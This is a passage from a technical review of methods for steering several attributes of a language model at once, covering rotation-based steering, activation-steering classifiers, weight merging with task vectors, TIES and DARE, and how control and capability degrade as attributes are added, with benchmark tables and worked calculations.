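1. Give each attribute two axes. The main axis b̂ is its CAA vector, scaled to length 1. The second is at right angles to it and follows the largest remaining variation among the example pairs.
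2. Apply SVD to all the axes to find perpendicular directions for their joint subspace. For K attributes there are at most 2K.
3. At each token, compute a gate for every attribute: gₖ = max(0, −h·b̂ₖ). The gate is zero if h already points towards the attribute, and it opens wider the more h points away.
4. Add up the gated main axes, Σ gₖb̂ₖ, and scale the result to length 1. This is the target direction t.
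5. Split h into the part inside the joint subspace and the part outside, and point the inside part at the target without changing its length:

h′ = |h_inside| t + h_outside

If all the gates are closed, the token stays as it was.

Suppose caution and concision have perpendicular main axes, and ignore their second axes. A token at (−3, −4) has gates of 3 and 4, which give a target direction of (0.6, 0.8). Its inside part has length 5 and moves to (3, 4), so both attributes improve.

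A token at (−3, 4) is already concise, so only the caution gate opens. The target direction is then (1, 0) and the token moves to (5, 0), which erases its concision. This follows from the published pseudocode. Ghasemi and colleagues mention that the rotation may reduce to a single attribute's plane, which would prevent the loss here. A similar loss could still happen with three attributes and two open gates.

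Rotation can only redirect the part of the activation that is already in the subspace, so it has little effect when that part is small. ORBIT therefore has an optional boost that adds α Σ gₖδₖ after the rotation, where each δₖ is an attribute's CAA vector projected onto that attribute's plane. The vector already lies in the plane, so the projection leaves it unchanged and the boost is equivalent to gated CAA. With the boost on, ORBIT no longer keeps the activation's length constant.

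### ORBIT's results

Ghasemi and colleagues tested ORBIT on five of the ToneBank tones and on their own dataset, TraitFactory. TraitFactory has 13 traits and 1,077 questions whose answers would reveal the respondent's character. The main tests used deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy from this dataset. GPT-4o-mini scored each attribute from 0 to 10.

To keep a large rise in one attribute from hiding a fall in another, Ghasemi and colleagues use geometric gain. If Δₖ is the change in attribute k compared with the unsteered model, then

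geometric gain = ±(|Δ₁| × |Δ₂| × … × |Δ_K|)^(1/K)

with a plus sign only if every attribute improved. (They also add a tiny constant to each |Δₖ|.) Rises of 4 and 1 give 2, while a rise of 4 and a fall of 1 give −2. Negative values are hard to compare, because a rise of 9 and a fall of 1 give −3, which looks worse than a rise of 1 and a fall of 1.

The table shows the gain for one, two and three attributes.

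| Model and dataset | CAA | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, ToneBank | 2.52, 0.44, −0.13 | 1.24, −0.12, −0.06 | 2.76, 0.81, 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TraitFactory | 2.30, 0.49, 0.11 | 1.09, 0.22, 0.00 | 4.36, 2.32, 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ToneBank | 3.31, 1.18, −0.02 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 3.30, 1.42, 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TraitFactory | 2.84, 0.23, 0.06 | 0.93, 0.00, 0.00 | 3.13, 1.29, 0.61 |
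| Llama 3.1 8B, ToneBank | 2.54, 0.26, −0.07 | 0.53, −0.03, −1.01 | 2.94, 0.92, 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TraitFactory | 1.83, 0.99, 0.99 | 1.79, −0.40, 0.01 | 2.52, 1.67, 1.22 |

ORBIT's gain was positive in every row, and its advantage was largest for the TraitFactory traits. For three tones, the gain was small in all three models. In a typical answer from either Llama model, ORBIT improved fewer than half of the three tones. On a 100-point scale, ORBIT's coherence was on average only about two points higher than CAA's.

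The judge's scores seem to depend on how many tones it rates at once. Each tone appears equally often at every combination size, so the average score without steering should stay the same. In Llama 3.2 3B, this average rose from 3.80 for one tone to 5.06 for two and 5.22 for three, and it rose similarly in the other two models. Methods tested on the same number of tones are still comparable, but the judge may account for part of the drop in gain from one tone to three.

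This also affects the tests with four and five tones in Llama 3.1 8B. ORBIT scored 5.16 and 4.90, ahead of CAA (4.64 and 4.58) and K-Steering (4.08 and 4.15). But the unsteered model averaged 5.16 with three tones, and the results for four and five include no unsteered score. Quite possibly, none of the methods did better than leaving the model alone.

Ghasemi and colleagues tested general ability on six benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K. Most scores stayed within 3 points of the unsteered model. When Qwen2.5 7B was steered on three attributes, GSM8K stayed at 85% and HellaSwag changed most, falling from 69% to 65%. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so a real loss of several points could easily go unnoticed.

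### Results that change with the tester

K-Steering beat CAA in its developers' tests but barely changed the model in ORBIT's tests, where Ghasemi and colleagues used a smaller classifier with less training. Their classifier had 128 hidden units and trained for 5 passes over the data, compared with 256 units and 30 passes in the original. They also searched for the steering strength, α, between 1 and 32 instead of between 0.1 and 1,024. A classifier with less training tends to have smaller gradients, so K-Steering may have needed a strength above 32 to have much effect.

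MSRS had a similar reversal. Both research groups steered Llama 3 8B towards helpful, coherent and brief answers on HelpSteer and used GPT-4o to score the answers from 0 to 4. The table gives the scores for helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, in that order. Lower verbosity is better.

| Method | Tested by Jiang and colleagues | Tested by Ghasemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.76, 3.41, 2.33 | 3.47, 3.68, 2.71 |
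| MAT-Steer | 3.84, 3.63, 2.29 | 3.23, 3.46, 2.89 |
| MSRS | 3.89, 3.96, 2.04 | 3.26, 3.48, 2.71 |
| ORBIT | not tested | 3.47, 3.76, 2.50 |

MSRS improved every measure in the first column. In the second, it made answers less helpful and less coherent without making them shorter, even though Ghasemi and colleagues used its released code. The unsteered scores also differ between the columns, so the prompts or the judge's instructions must have differed. ORBIT ran without its boost here and left helpfulness almost unchanged.

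Calibration can decide such comparisons. Ogasawara and colleagues tried to repeat MAT-Steer's tests and found that their unsteered Llama 3.1 8B already scored 89.0 on Toxigen, where the original study had reported 48.1. Their own methods gained about 10 points on average, but only when they limited the range of steering strengths. Without the limit, the methods did worse than a plain difference of averages. (One of K-Steering's developers also worked on this study, so it is not entirely independent.)

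The choice of judge seems to matter less. Ghasemi and colleagues rescored the Qwen2.5 7B answers on TraitFactory with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose scores correlated at 0.775 with GPT-4o-mini's. Both judges ranked the methods in the same order with two and three attributes. With a single attribute, they differed on whether ORBIT or CAA came first.

Independent evidence covers only the control of one attribute at a time. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, including Spherical Steering, which uses rotation, and ODESteer, which follows the gradient of a learned function. No activation-editing method produced more of the target concept than prompting did without also causing more side effects. Methods with a trained intervention tended to balance the two better than those without one, which suggests that training can be worthwhile.

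That cost returns whenever the health service adds an attribute such as warmth.

| Method | Work needed to add an attribute |
|---|---|
| K-Steering | Retrain the classifier, then search for α for each new combination |
| MSRS | Find the subspaces again, then retrain |
| ORBIT | Compute two new axes and repeat the SVD, then tune the boost for each new combination |

Jiang and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to find the subspaces for three attributes with 1,000 examples each, before any training. MSRS adds a modest delay while the model runs, taking 120 milliseconds per token compared with 111 for CAA and 102 without steering.

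### Whether constant length protects quality

Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that ORBIT can steer traits that are hard to change, such as deception, because rotation keeps the activation's length stable and so can be applied at every layer. Their measurements only partly support this. They varied the boost on pairs of traits in Qwen2.5 7B and scaled CAA by the same multipliers.

| Multiplier | ORBIT, trait score | ORBIT, coherence | CAA, trait score | CAA, coherence |
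|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.43 | 86.2 | 2.13 | 92.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.99 | 85.5 | 2.16 | 90.1 |
| 1 | 3.51 | 82.2 | 2.02 | 45.8 |
| 2 | 4.12 | 56.6 | 1.90 | 6.0 |

CAA with a multiplier of 0 is the unsteered model. Compared with that baseline, ORBIT's rotation alone raised the trait score by 0.30 and lowered coherence by 6.7 points, although it kept the activation's length constant. Adding a boost of 1, which changes the length, raised the score by another 1.08 and lowered coherence by another 4 points. Most of the increase in trait score therefore came from the addition.

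ORBIT still did far better than CAA at the same multipliers. Its gates may explain much of this, since they skip any token that already points towards all the attributes. Ghasemi and colleagues also report that applying the same fixed boost to every token could reduce coherence when they steered several attributes.

Simpler rotations kept text coherent mainly because they had little effect on behaviour. When Ghasemi and colleagues rotated separately for empathy and sycophancy and then combined the results, coherence in Llama 3.2 3B stayed above 90, but the sycophancy score never rose above 2.00, compared with 1.94 without steering. ORBIT reached 3.44 at a coherence of 89.7. For concise and expert, the pair with opposed vectors, ORBIT averaged 7.03, only slightly more than the best simple rotation at 6.91.

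A fairer test would compare methods that turn the activation by the same angle. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) matches two kinds of rotation this way, but varies plain addition by its coefficient, from −10 to 10. Addition also turns the activation, so it can be measured by angle too. In the example with a length of 13, adding 8 turns the whole activation by 35° and the rotation turns it by 40°. If text lost as much coherence per degree under addition as under rotation, then keeping the activation's length constant would not be what protects quality.

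## Merging separately trained weight changes

An engineer must retrain K-Steering or MSRS whenever the health service adds an attribute. Merging avoids this by training for one attribute at a time and combining the results afterwards with simple arithmetic. Each result is the difference between a fine-tuned copy and the original model, known as a task vector. If θ is the list of all the weights in a model, then

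τ = θ(tuned) − θ(base)

The merged model is

θ(merged) = θ(base) + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Each λ sets how strongly its task vector is applied. With a single task vector, λ = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ pushes the model away from the attribute. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method with one λ for the whole sum, chosen using held-out data. Later work, such as *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), gives each task vector its own λ.

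Only the individual weight changes need gradient training, so adding them together still counts as composition without retraining. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines merging as combining the parameters of several networks into one model without additional training.

In an early test, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning directly on non-toxic comments did worse on both measures (1.8% and 17.2). They also added task vectors for image classification. Merging two tasks kept 98.9% of the accuracy of separate models on average, and merging all eight kept 91.2%.

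### How a weight change differs from a steering vector

A steering vector at constant strength adds the same amount at every token it acts on. The effect of a weight change depends on the token. In the simplest case, the change to a matrix W is the product of two vectors, b and a:

W′ = W + b aᵀ

For an input x, the matrix's output then changes by b(a·x), which is a steering vector b whose strength, a·x, depends on the input, much like a gate. A LoRA of rank 16 adds 16 such changes to each matrix it modifies. Although ordinary steering vectors don't vary with the input in this way, Xu and colleagues found that capability falls along similar curves for both methods as control increases.

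The change acts on every token, including those in the user's question. It adds no overhead while the model runs, because the merged model has exactly as many weights as the original. But the mix is fixed, so an operator who wants more caution for one user than for another must either store a second set of merged weights or keep the changes separate and compute them alongside the model at every token.

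Two details can spoil a merge of LoRA weight changes, known as adapters. An adapter consists of two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product is the weight change. An engineer has to add the products and not the matrices, since

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

and nobody trained the last two terms. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) gives this reason for merging the products.

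The other problem is rounding. Many models store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that loses any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared 51 fine-tuned models with their adapters merged and unmerged. To pass, a merged model had to match at least 99% of the unmerged model's answers and keep its main results within 2 percentage points. Only 3 of the 51 passed. Most differences were small, but merging weakened the effect of one training method that made small changes to many weights, probably because rounding erased some of those changes.

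### When two changes disagree in sign

Suppose a model had only two weights. Training for caution raises both, while training for concision lowers the first and raises the second.

| Change | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Concision | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Plain sum | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| TIES-Merging | +0.5 | +0.25 |

In the plain sum, the changes to the first weight almost cancel, so neither attribute gets what its training found useful there. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, propose a way to avoid this:

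1. Trim each task vector by keeping only its largest values, for example the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining values and note the sign of the total.
3. Average the values that have this sign and ignore the others.

The method then multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the original weights. Trimming alone does little harm. On eleven tasks, task vectors that kept only their largest 20% of values worked about as well as complete ones.

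If trimming keeps all the values in the example, the first weight's total is +0.1, which is positive, so TIES-Merging uses only the caution vector's +0.5. Both values for the second weight are positive, so it uses their average, 0.25.

On the first weight, this keeps caution's change of +0.5 and discards concision's change of −0.4. The result is further from concision's target than the +0.1 from plain addition. The method can work only if each attribute's changes are kept on enough of the weights that matter for that attribute.

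In tests by Yadav and colleagues, TIES-Merging usually beat plain addition. On T5-Large, an older language model, it averaged 76.9% on the merged tasks, compared with 73.3% for plain addition and 88.8% for separately fine-tuned models. Its advantage over plain addition has not carried over reliably to newer models. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged up to twelve fine-tuned versions of each base model, across four model families and 16 benchmarks. Only plain addition reliably produced a model better than the base and every version in the merge. TIES-Merging gave no such gains and lowered performance when poorly tuned. The findings differ partly because beating every model in the merge is harder than beating other merging methods.

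Opposite signs may also be an unreliable indication that two behaviours conflict. Yadav and colleagues found opposite signs even among models trained on the same task, so some of them probably come from chance differences between training runs.

### Merging models trained on rewards

In 2023, two groups merged models that had been tuned to different preferences with reinforcement learning. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B separately on two rewards for each task, such as completeness and factual accuracy for news summaries, then averaged the two sets of weights in varying proportions. This is the task-vector formula with λs that sum to 1, so strengthening one attribute weakens the other.

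The averaged models did better than a straight-line compromise. If one model scored 10 and 0 on the two rewards and the other scored 0 and 10, an even mix would score above 5 on both. Rame and colleagues also trained models directly on weighted sums of the rewards, which takes a new training run for every mix. They compared the two approaches by the area between the achieved scores and an ideal point, where less is better. On news summaries, the area was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for direct training. On summaries of Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for merging and 1.186 for direct training.

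In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) chose preferences that conflict more directly. They trained six versions of Tulu 7B, one for each option in three pairs: simple or expert, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. A user picks one option from each pair, which gives eight possible combinations, and the method averages the weights of the three matching models.

One study compared merging with training a single model on all eight combinations of three preferences. GPT-4 preferred the merged models in 53% of the comparisons that were not ties, but human raters preferred them in only 44%. An answer won if it did better on more of the three preferences than it did worse on, so it could win while failing one of them completely. GPT-4 also judged general helpfulness, and the merged models did about as well as the original Tulu, so adding the preferences did little harm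 to helpfulness.

The benefit was clearer when Jang and colleagues added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic. Merging required two new training runs, while the joint model had to be retrained on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 rated the merged models better in 59% of comparisons, excluding ties.

### Five personality traits in one model

In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) tested merging on the Big Five personality traits. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for a high and a low version of each trait, using 10,000 dialogues for each of the ten versions. GPT-4 or a similar model then scored interview answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

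Single task vectors gave fine control. The trait score's correlation with λ was above 0.9 as λ rose from 0.1 to 2.0, and the agreeableness vectors covered nearly the whole scale, from 1.1 to 4.9. AlpacaEval scores stayed stable, even at twice the strength of the fine-tuned model.

With five vectors in one model, AlpacaEval scores dropped once the sum of the λs exceeded 2.0. Sun and colleagues therefore limited each λ to between 0.1 and 0.4. Within that range, the average correlation between λ and the trait score was 0.58 for plain addition. This drop from 0.9 overstates the interference, because a correlation tends to shrink over a narrower range of strengths, even if each vector works as well as before.

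The comparison between merging methods avoids this problem because all the methods used the same range. TIES-Merging also reached a correlation of 0.58. DARE, which sets a random share of each task vector's values to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate, raised it to 0.65. Sun and colleagues set half of each vector's values to zero, so two vectors would both change a given weight only a quarter of the time.

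The ten vectors had cosine similarities above 0.3, apparently because each had learned a conversational style along with its trait. Adding five such vectors adds the shared style five times. If each had length 1 and every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.3, their sum would have a length of 3.3, compared with 2.2 for vectors at right angles. The shared style may explain why the total of the λs mattered for AlpacaEval.

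Subtracting the vectors gives further evidence that they share a component. In Sun and colleagues' table, subtracting either the high-trait or the low-trait vector lowered the score for all five traits, although they state that subtracting a low-trait vector raised the trait. The models also began to answer that, as an AI, they had no feelings. Subtracting any of the vectors seems to have stopped the models from talking like a person, which affected the scores more than the change in the trait did.

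### Weight changes compared with activation steering

Contrastive weight steering (CWS), from *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), is designed to remove such shared content. It fine-tunes one copy of the model towards an attribute and another away from it, then uses the difference between their weights. Whatever both copies learned, such as the format of the examples, should largely cancel, as it does in CAA.

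In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) compared CWS with ordinary task vectors, activation steering and their own method, TFTV. TFTV turns a steering vector into a weight change without fine-tuning. It uses the formula b aᵀ from above, with the steering vector as b, and computes a from the matrix and its average input so that the strength a·x is positive for typical examples of the trait.

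For each method, they kept the setting with the highest trait score among those that scored at least 70 out of 100 for coherence. The table gives the trait score, followed by GSM8K accuracy in percent.

| Model and trait | Unedited | Activation steering | Task vector | CWS | TFTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, evil | 0 / 77.1 | 14.1 / 75.8 | 95.6 / 60.0 | 90.7 / 74.5 | 63.3 / 76.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 17.0 / 77.1 | 61.5 / 73.1 | 94.5 / 76.4 | 99.1 / 36.1 | 98.6 / 73.4 |
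| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 3.6 / 77.1 | 63.9 / 75.4 | 89.6 / 76.0 | 87.1 / 77.4 | 94.6 / 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, evil | 0 / 78.5 | 8.6 / 78.3 | 74.5 / 74.3 | 65.6 / 76.7 | 62.0 / 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, hallucination | 11.5 / 78.5 | 89.0 / 71.6 | 74.0 / 79.5 | 100.0 / 63.8 | 99.8 / 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, sycophancy | 4.4 / 78.5 | 90.5 / 75.7 | 60.1 / 78.2 | 91.0 / 63.8 | 89.8 / 77.5 |

Weight changes could make the models far more evil than activation steering could before the text lost coherence. In most rows, though, the trait scores differ too much to show which method reduces capability less for the same effect. The closest match is sycophancy in Qwen2.5, where three methods scored about 90. GSM8K scores fell by 2.8 points with activation steering, 14.7 with CWS and 1.1 with TFTV, while MMLU scores hardly changed. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single row, and Perin and colleagues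 had an interest in TFTV doing well.

The worst capability loss came from suppressing a trait. CWS cut Llama's hallucination score from 97.5 to 3.3, but GSM8K accuracy fell to 0.3%, while MMLU was still at 64.2%. A model with that MMLU score can probably still do basic arithmetic, so it may have stopped giving definite answers.

Two TFTV changes with the same average input add up exactly as their steering vectors would, so opposed vectors cancel in the weights just as they do in the residual stream. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, go the other way and turn trained adapters into steering vectors. They measure how fast the activations at a layer change as each adapter's strength sₖ rises from zero, and average this rate over many prompts to get a vector vₖ. For small strengths,

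h′ ≈ h + s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …

For a given prompt, treating the merged adapters' effect as linear in their strengths gives an error of at most a constant times the sum of the squared strengths. Part of this error comes from terms with products such as s₁s₂, which represent the adapters' effects on each other. The adapters' effects should therefore nearly add when the adapters are weak and interfere more as they get stronger. Kunda and colleagues report that their vectors control both single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing activation steering. They also propose training a correction for each combination of adapters, which makes merging less convenient.

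### When merging fails

Two networks can do the same job with their internal units in different orders. If the first unit responds to dosage in one network and the fifth unit does in the other, averaging the weights mixes dosage with something unrelated. Yadav and colleagues cite work in which averaging networks trained entirely separately caused a catastrophic drop in accuracy. Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep its unit order. For example, the personality vectors also worked when Sun and colleagues added them to a Korean model built on the same Llama 3.1 8B.

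Rame and colleagues' mathematical justification for averaging holds only when fine-tuning has kept the weights close together. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) measured the capability lost when merging changes the weights too much. Merging four adapters one after another into Llama 3.1 8B lowered GSM8K accuracy from 70.7% to 60.3% and the score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 62.8% to 44.5%. With λ = 0.5, or with TIES-Merging, the change in GSM8K accuracy was within the margin of error and the coding loss was smaller. DARE, which had helped with personality traits, still lowered both scores considerably. The loss caused by a defective adapter can also look like interference between adapters. When one of the four was defective, the GSM8K loss from simple merging doubled to 21.7 points.

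An adapter trained only on cautious answers never learns to stay inactive on other inputs. *MORE* (2026) measured this problem in image generators, with one adapter per subject, such as a particular cat or toy. On the words for one subject, the other adapters together produced 8 times the output energy of the right adapter in a pool of 10, and 17 times in a pool of 20, so on average each wrong adapter responded almost as strongly as the right one. Language models may behave differently, but their adapters can also undo each other's training. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that merging can bring back step-by-step reasoning that should not appear in the answer, because the adapters conflict in the final layers.

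## What happens to control and quality as attributes are added

Each added control moves the model further from the state in which its developers trained it to work, whether the control acts on weights or activations. The health service may want its cautious, concise assistant to also be warm and use plain words, which makes four attributes. We can roughly calculate the expected loss of capability and compare it with results from a few experiments.

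### What the geometry predicts

The following estimate is derived from a theory and is not a published result. According to Wolf and colleagues, capability loss grows with the square of the added vector's length. Suppose that K steering vectors are at right angles to one another and each has length a. By Pythagoras' theorem, their sum has length a√K, and the square of that is Ka². Applying K controls at full strength should therefore cause K times as much capability loss as applying one. If caution alone lowers the MMLU score by 1 point, the four attributes together should lower it by 4.

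An operator who can accept only the capability loss of a single control has to keep the combined vector as long as that control's vector. Each of K attributes then gets 1/√K of its full push, which is 71% for two attributes, 58% for three and 50% for four. Averaging vectors of length 1 at a fixed α weakens each push further, to 1/K. It also shortens the combined vector, so quality should improve as the operator adds attributes. The table gives the push on each attribute and the capability loss, both relative to a single control.

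| Attributes | Full strength: push, loss | Fixed total length: push, loss | Mean of unit vectors: push, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 0.71, 1 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 0.58, 1 | 0.33, 0.33 |
| 4 | 1, 4 | 0.50, 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |

If the attributes need pushes of different sizes, the loss is proportional to the sum of the squared pushes. An attribute that needs only a small push therefore adds little loss. For example, one that needs 30% of the push that caution needs would add 9% to the loss from caution.

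Several things would break the calculation:

- The vectors may not be at right angles. If every pair has cosine similarity c, full pushes cost K/(1 + (K − 1)c) times as much as one. For four attributes that is 3.1 times at c = 0.1 and 5.7 times at c = −0.1.
- Behaviour may not follow the push in proportion. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, which tried strengths from 1 to 20, most traits peaked at a moderate strength and then weakened, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.
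- The loss may not be quadratic. It could rise suddenly once the activations leave the region that later layers can handle, or grow in a straight line if an attribute works against the task, as concision might in maths.
- Equal pushes may not do equal damage. *Steering at the Source* reports that coherence collapsed sooner and more steeply when the researchers strengthened an extreme trait than when they suppressed it.
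- The attributes may compete for space in the text, whatever the angles between their vectors.

Even steering vectors that are nearly at right angles can weaken each other's effects. In Llama 2 7B Chat, Ogasawara and colleagues found a cosine of 0.028 between the vectors for wealth seeking and myopia. Moving the wealth-seeking strength from −1 to 1 changed the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers, measured as a difference in logits, by 1.93 when they also steered myopia down, but by only 1.20 when they steered it up.

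### Two writing styles at a time

Subbiah and colleagues ran the most direct test of how many vectors can be combined in one model. They made vectors for 36 styles in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, taking the styles from PLUME, a benchmark of writing preferences in which each imaginary user wants several styles at once. One user, for example, wants emails that are sarcastic, exaggerated, informal and in the third person.

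They tuned each vector alone on short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, with five answers for each setting. They searched strengths from 1 to 5 at layers 16 and 20, then in steps of 0.1 around the best strength, and required an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100. Earlier studies had generally accepted 50. Five answers is a small sample, so a setting could pass by luck, and some tuned vectors still produced incoherent text, more often in Qwen. In Llama, the more common failure was that the style barely appeared.

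Styles that shape a whole text, such as bullet points, a step-by-step structure or a formal tone, worked best in both models. Rhyme and screenplay format were among the least effective. Rhyme matters mainly at the end of a line, so a constant push at every token does little to produce it.

Subbiah and colleagues then applied two vectors together, using the same kind of questions and the same judge. Orthogonalising the vectors or applying them at separate layers kept each one at or near its tuned strength, whereas using the tuned mean or the mean of unit vectors could reduce it. The table gives the average score for the two styles, with the change from steering each style alone in brackets.

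| Method | Qwen2.5 7B, style | Qwen2.5 7B, coherence | Llama 3.1 8B, style | Llama 3.1 8B, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 (−28.5) | 36.8 | 56.5 (−15.7) | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 49.9 (−26.6) | 40.5 | 53.0 (−18.9) | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 (−29.9) | 47.9 | 52.3 (−19.9) | 65.0 |
| Unit vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 (−40.1) | 97.0 | 46.2 (−25.7) | 94.5 |
| Unit vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 (−20.1) | 75.9 | 49.2 (−22.7) | 87.6 |

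Every method weakened the styles by at least 15 points. The first three methods' style scores are too close to rank, given standard errors of 3 to 4 points, but all three left coherence well below the floor of 75 used for single vectors.

This roughly fits the calculation. If ordinary answers score about 95 for coherence and tuning each vector lowered that to the floor of 75, two vectors at full strength should lose 40 points and end at 55. Orthogonalising the vectors and applying them at separate layers gave scores of 56 and 48 in Llama, but 37 and 41 in Qwen, so Qwen seems to have lost more than expected from the geometry. The starting score of 95 is an assumption, and many vectors probably stopped short of the floor, which would make the expected loss smaller and the excess larger.

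The unit-vector method did better on coherence partly because it steered less. With α at twice the average vector length, each of the two attributes gets a steering strength of one average length, which is about the lowest strength tried in the first search for single vectors.

Weaker steering did not always reduce style, though. In Qwen at layer 20, the unit vectors scored higher than separate layers on both style and coherence. The tuned mean differs from separate layers only for pairs that share a best layer, where it halves both strengths. In Llama, this raised average coherence by 17 points and hardly changed the style score. Two vectors at full strength had probably gone past the point where more steering produces more of the style.

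Subbiah and colleagues also suggest that one style often dominates the other, especially with unit vectors. In Qwen at layer 20, the style listed first averaged 63.0 and the second 49.7. One style may dominate within individual pairs, but these averages can't measure that. The mean of two vectors is the same in either order, so the gap must come from which styles happened to be listed first.

### From one style to four

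For the longer test, Subbiah and colleagues applied one to four styles at once on PLUME's tasks, 125 summaries and 100 emails. GPT-4o scored each text from −2 to 2 on how well it matched each preference, and another model scored coherence.

The style score fell under every method as more vectors were added, and with four vectors most methods scored zero or below. A judge might give a negative score to a plain summary that ignores a request for rhyme, so a negative score does not necessarily mean that steering produced the opposite style. The unit-vector methods kept output much more coherent than the other methods, whose output became incoherent as vectors were added. Unit vectors at layer 20 gave the best balance in Qwen, and the tuned mean gave the best balance in Llama.

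As the calculation predicts, when unit vectors were averaged, coherence rose with each added attribute while the styles faded, because each vector's push shrank to 1/K of its full strength. The geometry also gives a way to raise α with the number of attributes so that the total length stays the same. In Qwen at layer 20, α was 58, and two vectors gave a coherence of 75.9 on the short questions. Keeping that total length would require an α of 71 for three vectors and 82 for four. Each style would then keep 82% and 71% of the push it had with two, compared with 67% and 50% at a fixed α. These figures assume the vectors are at right angles, and Subbiah and colleagues did not test raising α in this way.

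Style scores and coherence both fell with the methods that kept each vector near its tuned strength. The drop in style scores is harder to explain by geometry alone, because the push on each style stayed about the same. One likely reason is that four equal vectors at right angles add up to a vector twice as long as each one, and a single trait can also weaken when its vector is applied at double strength. Incoherent text also has little style for a judge to detect.

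Some of the low scores have nothing to do with the number of vectors. Subbiah and colleagues tuned the strengths on short questions, and even single vectors often lost much of their effect on summaries and emails. Summaries suffered more, perhaps because they are usually impersonal. A vector that barely works alone on summaries can't be expected to work when combined with three others. The size of the drop is uncertain because the short questions had different judges and scales from the summaries and emails.

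### Lost quality or lost control

When an attribute is added, quality falls if the operator keeps each control at full strength. The operator can instead lower the strengths until quality is acceptable, but then the controls get weaker and the quality score hardly moves. If strength was tuned to protect coherence, a finding that coherence was preserved mostly confirms that the tuning worked.

When Ghasemi and colleagues used ORBIT to control one, two and then three tones at once in Llama 3.2 3B, coherence stayed at about 88 out of 100, but the share of targeted tones that improved fell from 97% to 55% and then 48%. The coherence scores alone therefore don't show the loss of control.

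In the two-style tests by Subbiah and colleagues, using separate layers in Qwen lowered the style score by 27 points and left the text incoherent. Using unit vectors at layer 16 lowered the style score by 40 points but left coherence at 97. The style and coherence scores mean little without each other, and two methods can be compared fairly only at equal quality or equal control.

The choice of quality measure also matters. In *Steering at the Source*, perplexity did not fully reflect the difference in coherence between strengthening and suppressing a trait, and instruction-following scores fell too late to give warning. An operator who added several attributes while keeping only those two scores at acceptable levels could still get confused answers.

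### General ability by number of attributes

Coherence is not the same as ability, and very few experiments measure MMLU, mathematics or helpfulness as the number of attributes changes. Two of the methods already described have MMLU scores for one, two and three attributes. With ORBIT, Qwen2.5 7B scored 65%, 66% and 65%, compared with 67% unsteered, and its GSM8K score did not change. K-Steering left the MMLU score of Llama 3.2 3B unchanged in all three cases.

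These flat lines are weak evidence that adding attributes causes no further loss. ORBIT tunes its boost separately for each combination to keep the text coherent, so the strength may have fallen as the number of attributes rose. The calculation predicts a constant loss when the total length is fixed. ORBIT's benchmarks were also so small that a score of 85% has a 95% interval of about ±7 points, which would hide a real loss of 1 point per attribute.

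Jiang and colleagues tested MSRS on up to ten attributes at once. For each attribute and group size, they drew five random sets of other attributes, trained the controls in each group together and averaged the results. Most attributes improved strongly in groups of two to four and less in groups of five to eight. In groups of nine or ten, some fell to their unsteered level or below. The researchers think that strong attributes such as refusal and style dominated the shared subspace at the expense of weaker ones.

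The sharp fall in AlpacaEval wins as the groups of attributes grew may reflect lost control of one attribute rather than a loss of general helpfulness, because instruction following was one of the attributes MSRS trained for. Jiang and colleagues tested MMLU and other general benchmarks, but not for different numbers of attributes.

In the MSRS paper, average performance fitted a quadratic in the number of attributes, with an R² of 0.95. The quadratic law concerns the length of the added vector, and for equal vectors at right angles it predicts a loss that grows linearly with their number, so this fit does not support it. The MSRS components were also trained separately for each group of attributes, and larger groups used more directions, so neither the strength nor the size of the intervention stayed fixed.

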